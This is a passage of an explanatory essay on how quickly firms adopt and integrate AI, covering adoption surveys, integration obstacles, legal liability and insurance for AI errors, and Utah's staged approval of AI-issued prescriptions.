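Adoption is therefore speeding up. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, on which the share of users *s* follows

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a+kt$$

Here *t* is time in years, *a* sets the starting point and *k* is the speed. The speed is about 0.5 for both the American averages and the German rise from 26% to 37%. At the average American speed, half of firms would use AI by early 2029. At the speed of the last two averages, about 0.64, half would use it by mid-2028. Both dates assume that later adopters behave like earlier ones.

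At METR's latest doubling rate, AI time horizons would have grown about fivefold between the first average and the last, while the share of firms using AI grew by 30%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because a share can't exceed 100%. Adoption shows no sudden jump so far, though Aschenbrenner predicted one only once the drop-in worker arrived.

Firms have also predicted their own AI use fairly accurately. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later. The share using AI reached 25% by November.

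### Many users, little integration

Large firms use AI more than small ones, which seems to contradict Amodei's account of slow sales to large companies. But a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If each of ten departments had an independent 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Willison's chart also shows slightly more AI use among firms with one to four employees (23.3%) than among those with five to nine (21.1%). The smallest firms have few systems to connect and need almost nobody's approval.

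Most of the AI use that firms report needs little integration. In the survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, the most common tasks for generative AI were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). A person can do all of these by pasting text into a chat window. Firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing, and wholesalers were among the slower adopters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that two thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create them.

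According to Destatis, 28% of German firms that use AI use it for accounting, controlling or financial administration. That is about one in ten firms overall, though it includes firms where someone asks a chatbot about a tax rule as well as firms with an invoice agent.

MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos. Half of small-business workers used AI at work, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers, automated work with minimal human involvement. More workers said that employees had driven adoption by trying tools themselves (19%) than said that the organisation had directed it (11%).

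Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. We would expect this difference if connecting an agent has a large fixed cost, as customising the bakery's computer-vision system does.

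### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Costa's *The Deployment Wall* opens with a widely quoted statistic from MIT's Project NANDA, which found in 2025 that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. This seems to show that firms get almost nothing from such projects. The research drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments.

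A useful project can have no measurable effect on profit, so this finding does not show that "95% of AI pilots fail", as people often shorten it. If the invoice agent saves the wholesaler's clerk three minutes on each of 2,000 invoices a month, it saves $36,000 a year at $30 an hour. If the firm's yearly sales are $60 million, that is 0.06% of sales, and an ordinary change in fuel prices or customer orders could hide it. Pilots also often run briefly and with few users, so their effect on profit would usually be small even if the full project later paid off.

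The three kinds of evidence are also hard to combine into one percentage. An interview about a company's plans doesn't measure returns, and 300 deployments could give a precise failure rate only if they were a fair sample of all deployments. Without a matching figure for ordinary software pilots, nobody can tell how much of the 95% is specific to AI. And the models firms tested in 2025 were much weaker than today's.

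Costa uses the 95% figure to argue that the obstacle is deployment, not model quality. But the profit figures would look the same whether a pilot failed because the model made too many mistakes, because it lacked the right data, or because staff ignored it. Costa's six-stage model doesn't confirm the 95% figure either, because Costa chose its illustrative success rates to be consistent with such studies' findings.

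The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is better evidence that large effects are still rare. About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The number is similar to NANDA's, but it describes whole firms, most of which use AI lightly, and doesn't show that their projects failed.

### What firms name as the obstacle

Eurostat asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it to give their reasons, and they can choose several. The AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry compared the answers from two years in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Destatis has published German answers for 2026:

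| Reason | EU, 2024 | EU, 2025 | Germany, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% | 65% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% | 60% |
| Data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% | 61% |
| AI isn't useful for the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% | 18% |

Germany may always have differed from the EU average, so only the first two columns show a change over time. Between 2024 and 2025, concern about data protection rose by about four percentage points and the share that saw no use for AI fell by about three. Both changes are small and in the direction that critics of fast integration would expect, but two years of data are too few to show a trend. The percentages can also change without any firm changing its mind, because firms that solve their problems leave the group.

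These answers come only from the 11.1% of EU firms in the survey that had considered AI but were not using it in 2025. The 70% of them that cited a lack of expertise therefore make up under 8% of all firms. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) uses shares of all firms. Among companies with 50 to 249 staff, it reports that 15.4% in Denmark and 14.0% in Finland cited a lack of expertise, compared with 10.5% across the EU, although both countries are usually among the leaders in AI adoption. This may be because more Danish and Finnish firms had considered AI, which a firm has to do before it can report what stopped it.

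The surveys don't show whether firms now worry less about model quality and more about review and approval. The published reasons don't include AI making too many mistakes, its work taking too long to check, or an internal committee not having approved it. A firm that rejected an unreliable agent might choose "not useful" or blame its own lack of expertise.

The other German answers are closer to the wholesaler's five parts of integration. Incompatible equipment, software or systems put off 47% of the firms that had considered AI, poor or missing data 41%, and cost 36%. A more capable model could reduce the incompatibility by writing connectors or operating existing software through its screen interface. It could clean up duplicate records but couldn't supply facts nobody had recorded. It might also make up for some missing expertise by explaining how to set itself up. It could explain data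 protection law, but the firm would still be responsible for complying.

Firms that already have agents may face different obstacles. Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology — It's Psychology* summarises a talk by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni and Thomas McKinlay, founder of Science Says. Puntoni and McKinlay argue that staff hold back because they doubt that an agent is competent, don't trust it or don't want to hand over control. They recommend telling users what the agent can't do and having it check in at important decisions. Their evidence includes interviews with leaders at Google, ServiceNow, Zapier and Workato, which sell AI or automation software and so have a reason to think the technology is ready.

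### Remote work as groundwork

Some firms may find AI cheaper to integrate because they have already done part of the work. In *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2025), Schubert, an economist at UCLA, tested whether firms that moved to remote work during the Covid pandemic later adopted generative AI faster. Schubert used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to September 2024 and counted mentions of generative AI as a sign of adoption, because the data don't show what firms used.

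Simply comparing firms with more and less remote work would be misleading, since a software company is likely to have both more remote staff and more AI than a restaurant. Schubert therefore looked for outside pressures, unrelated to AI, that pushed some firms towards remote work. One was long commutes in the places where a firm hired, which made working from home more attractive to staff. The other was competition for workers from employers that were likely to offer remote jobs. Schubert combined each with a measure of how far the firm's own jobs could be done remotely.

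This method, called instrumental variables, divides one effect by another:

$$\text{effect of remote work on AI hiring}=\frac{\text{effect of the pressure on AI hiring}}{\text{effect of the pressure on remote work}}$$

Suppose firms under strong pressure have a remote share five percentage points higher than similar firms, and the share of their job advertisements that mention generative AI is 0.3 points higher. The method then attributes 0.06 points of AI hiring to each point of remote work. In Schubert's actual estimate, a remote share 10 points higher raised hiring for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 points by 2024, or at least 0.06 points for each point of remote work. Between occupations within the same firm, a remote share 10 points higher was associated with a 2.2-point increase in this hiring.

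The result is valid only if the pressure affected AI hiring solely through remote work. Cities with long commutes may also have more AI specialists, which would make the estimate too high. Schubert reduced this risk by adjusting for industry, firms' technology skills before the pandemic, and how suitable their jobs were for AI.

Schubert's proposed explanation is a "technology ladder", in which investing in one technology makes the next cheaper to adopt. Firms that went remote hired more people with skills in data management and machine learning, and the effect on AI was stronger at firms that already had more technology skills. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* gives the earlier example of firms that had a head start on remote work because they had issued laptops and set up secure servers before the pandemic.

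Remote work also moves conversations into writing. If the wholesaler's finance manager had worked from home, the instruction to hold off paying the packaging company might have been in a message that an agent could read. The firm would then have unknowingly done some of its AI integration work when it moved to remote work in 2020.

But Schubert's results also suggest that some firms may have turned to AI because remote work was going badly, not because they had prepared well. Firms with stronger management and communication skills were less likely to adopt AI after going remote, while firms that later ordered staff back to the office were more likely to adopt it. After ChatGPT's release, firms whose jobs were most exposed to AI also cut the remote share of their hiring by about 19% compared with similar firms.

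If the ladder explanation is right, firms with tidy records adopt AI first, so their integration costs are a poor guide to what other firms will pay. The cost of connecting any given firm could fall each year while the typical new customer still paid as much as before, because the remaining firms had messier records.

### A small company that automates and hires

A very small company has little bureaucracy, so it is easier to see what work remains when approval is quick. In *Transcript*, Shipper describes Every, a company that publishes essays and builds software. Everyone there uses programming agents such as Claude Code or Codex every day, and Shipper says you are as likely to meet an agent as a person in the company's chat channels. Every has grown from four people to around 30 since GPT-3, and it was still hiring in May 2026.

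Shipper's explanation is that AI makes ordinary expert work easier to produce, so people outside a profession start doing it. At Every, operations staff submit code and engineers write essays. Much of this work is nearly right but doesn't quite fit the situation, so an expert has to finish it. Brandon Gell, the chief operating officer, recalls that he sent code to an engineer without knowing whether it worked, and that the engineer liked the idea but redid the code completely.

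Every's experts now write rules and review guidelines that catch poor submissions before a person reads them. This integration work appeared after the agents had access to everything they needed, and it resembles the shift from writing to reviewing at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. One employee also used AI to build a complete email inbox in a month or two, which Shipper thinks would have been impossible without these tools.

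Every's growth doesn't show that automation creates jobs in general, because a company with more customers usually hires more people and nobody knows how many Every would have hired without AI. Shipper's observation that agents have been less valuable the further they work from a person is more useful. He expects people to keep deciding what is worth doing even after AI becomes much more capable, because developers build agents to do what users want. Even if he is right, each person could direct far more agents, and a company might then need fewer people for the same work.

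### More spending, for two possible reasons

Costa reports that companies' spending on generative AI tripled in a year, to about $37 billion, and cites the investor Menlo Ventures' finding that integration and maintenance make up most of the cost. This could mean that integration is still expensive, or that models have become good enough to make integration worth buying.

Total spending on integration can rise because each project costs more or because firms take on more projects. If the cost of connecting an agent fell from $100,000 to $50,000 and four times as many firms bought one, total spending would double, and an observer who saw only the total might conclude that integration had become harder. None of these surveys tracks the cost of the same kind of project, such as an invoice agent for a firm of 150 people, from one year to the next, which would be needed to tell the two explanations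 apart.

Both readings can be right for different firms. Costa accepts that a very small organisation with simple data and few legal obligations may face much less of this work, and that model quality may matter more to it than deployment. A company like Every could then benefit from a better model almost at once, while a large bank with the same model is still deciding who may see which records.

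### Productivity so far

More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI let an executive do three hours' work in that time, it would save 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. It isn't surprising that most of the executives have noticed no effect on their firm as a whole.

Employers expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8% while reducing employment by 0.7%. Spread evenly, the productivity gain would be a little under half a percentage point a year. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

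In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the business association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI adoption across Europe went with higher output per worker, especially where firms used AI for image recognition or to automate processes. The fixed-effects regression controls for differences that stay constant over time, such as a country's long-standing wealth, but it can't rule out that rising productivity gave firms the money to buy AI.

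As in the J-curve, gains could also stay hidden for a while at firms whose staff are cleaning up data and rewriting procedures for agents. But most firms in the Census survey don't use AI, and most of the rest use it for only a few tasks, which require very little of this work.

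## Laws, liability and formal approval

Unclear legal consequences discouraged many of the European firms that considered AI but didn't adopt it. A capable model can explain the law, but it can't hold a licence, sign a contract in its own name or pay damages, so a person or company has to do these things.

The wholesaler's agent needs no licence because anyone may enter invoices, but prescribing medicine usually requires one. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, notes that most American states' medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed human issues each prescription. An AI could outperform every doctor in a state on tests and still have no right to prescribe there.

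### Who answers for an agent's act

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page explaining the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

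In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's defence implied that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers also based the award on negligence, finding that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. A more accurate model could therefore reduce how often a company has to pay, but it wouldn't shift responsibility to anyone else.

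The appeals court's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity implies that the person who uses an agent may also be responsible for what it does. The wholesaler both deploys and uses its agent, so it could be held responsible under either line of reasoning. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the right supplier will still expect the wholesaler to pay.

Developers can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens candidates. The judge reasoned that employers might have delegated rejecting candidates to Workday, but did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated.

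The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when it is likely. A developer can also be liable for faults that its later updates introduce.

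The directive would do little for the wholesaler, however, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A payment to the wrong bank account is a purely financial loss, so the wholesaler would have to rely on its contract with the software vendor, and vendors usually limit what they will pay.

### Insurance for AI losses

The wholesaler could insure against such losses, but ordinary policies may not cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Specialists have begun to sell separate cover. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, insures against losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits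 against a standard it developed for AI agents.

Insurers are probably cautious partly because many of their customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 through an agent's mistake. The expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer will get about ten claims in a typical year. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, it will pay nothing in most years, but about once a century it will owe the 1,000 firms a total of $50 million.

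A better model may make such a fault rarer, but it won't make the firms' losses independent. An insurer also can't fully rely on claims records from before a model upgrade. Audits and records of past performance help it set a price, so firms may have to produce them even when no regulator requires them.

### Utah's approval in stages

Utah has tried to build such a record for AI that prescribes medicine. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began using AI to issue acne prescriptions to adults in Utah under such an agreement.

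A patient verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software scores the acne and either chooses a treatment or refers the patient to a doctor. It can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review* adds that the agreement excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

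ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out three stages of review. The last column below assumes that each review takes a physician three minutes at $150 an hour:

| Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length | Review cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks | $15.00 |
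| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks | $7.50 |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month | None stated | $0.75 |

The cost of routine review falls to a twentieth of its starting level, even if the model never improves. Physicians must still examine every case that involves a side effect or a referral. Nolla charges patients about $5 a month for the app, so on these assumptions the first stage would use up three months of a patient's fees.

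To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A more capable model is more likely to meet the agreement target. If the target applied to 100 independent prescriptions, software with a true agreement rate of 98% would have about a 98% chance of passing, compared with about 6% for software with a true rate of 90%.

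But capability can't shorten the minimum periods, so even flawless software couldn't reach the third stage before 28 December, twelve weeks after the launch. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), but the state still required physicians to approve the first 100 live prescriptions.

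A slow start makes sense because, by the sample-size rule from the invoice example, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would show only that the rate of such events is probably below 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that mostly causes dryness and peeling, but not for a heart drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

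### What the state waives and what it keeps

Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also may not use the waiver for any service that its proposal didn't describe. If a new model could treat eczema in addition to acne, Nolla would need the state's permission before offering eczema treatment.

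Doctronic, a health company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), Utah's licensing division promises not to act against the company for letting AI authorise renewals. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. Patients keep their right to sue, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

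Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or to bear the risk themselves, before they enrol a patient. A start-up with excellent software but no insurer and little money therefore can't take part. Each prescription also goes out under a licensed physician's name and number, even if no physician has read it.

### Accountability as the boundary

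*Redrawing the AI Map*, by Hydari and Muzaffar, distinguishes the interface boundary, where people start a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where someone reviews the result, keeps the evidence and takes responsibility for it. Keeping a physician's name on an AI's prescription is an example of this division. Agents make the interface boundary cheap to move, since a general assistant can call an outside service to read invoices, search case law or analyse a scan. The accountability boundary moves only if the customer can cheaply check whether the work is right and can pass on responsibility for it.

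Both conditions have to hold. A lawyer can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists, but still answers to the court for the brief. Applied to familiar work, the theory predicts:

| Work | Cheap to check? | Can responsibility move? | What a firm can hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts from standard invoices | Yes | Yes, by contract | The whole task |
| Preparing a court brief | Partly | No | Searches and citation checks, but not the filing |
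| Giving an audit opinion | No | No | Limited analyses under the auditor's control |

Hydari and Muzaffar support the theory with illustrations, not measurements, so they don't show how much time accountability adds. The Utah pilots suggest that it may add little once a regulator is satisfied. One physician could take responsibility for thousands of prescriptions and read only a tenth of them. Most of the labour would then disappear, and the remaining cost would be mainly the physician's share of the risk and the insurance premium.

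Similarly, in finance, robo-advisers (programs that choose investments for clients) operate under the same American registration rules as human advisers. Hydari and Muzaffar describe how staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission clarified in 2017 what such firms had to disclose, what they had to ask clients and how they should oversee their algorithms. The company registers, so a better algorithm doesn't need its own licence.

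Rules for lending also leave the lender accountable. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, or explain how to get them, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. A model that predicts defaults more accurately is of little use to the lender if nobody can find out why it refused someone. A more capable model might write clearer explanations, but the lender still has to make sure they give the real reasons.

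### Do competition and reliability loosen the rules?

People who expect fast adoption can reply that regulators will loosen their rules once AI proves reliable and customers want it. Utah's experience supports this view. In January 2026, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that AI could only handle refills and that a human doctor had to issue every initial prescription. Nine months later, Nolla's AI was issuing initial prescriptions. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, cited high prices, long waits and a shortage of workers as reasons to explore AI in healthcare. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

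Utah could move this quickly mainly because its legislature had already created an office with the power to waive rules. Demonstrated reliability mattered less than the speed suggests. About three months after Doctronic's service went live, physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents at that point, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

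In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about how it had learned of the Doctronic agreement, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot.

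Even so, approval became more demanding. Doctronic needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could ask to move to the second phase. The state changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, so ten groups would need 2,500. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Outside evaluators as well as clinicians now assess new applicants. Nolla agreed to have a physician chosen by the board oversee its reviews. Each agreement covers one company and one product, so a competitor can't reuse Nolla's approval.

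Illinois did not loosen its rules for therapy. In 2025, the state passed a law whose stated purpose, in the text reproduced by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, is to have qualified professionals deliver therapy. The law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist would, though professionals may use AI for administrative work. It sets no accuracy target that a company could meet to earn an exemption, so making a chatbot better at therapy would not make it legal unless the legislature changed the law.

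In the same year, Utah set standards for mental health chatbots that gave companies a defined way to offer them. Companies had access to the same models in both states, so capability can't explain the difference. Competition may still weaken Illinois's position if patients elsewhere do well with such tools and Illinois residents ask for them, or it could strengthen that position if a company in a more permissive state harms someone.

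The wholesaler's approvals are easier to change because most of them come from private firms. If its auditor insists on nine months, the wholesaler can propose stages like Nolla's or look for another auditor. The agent would enter its 500th invoice in about a week, and the auditor could then sample invoice amounts while still checking every tax code, since tax code errors take longer to surface.
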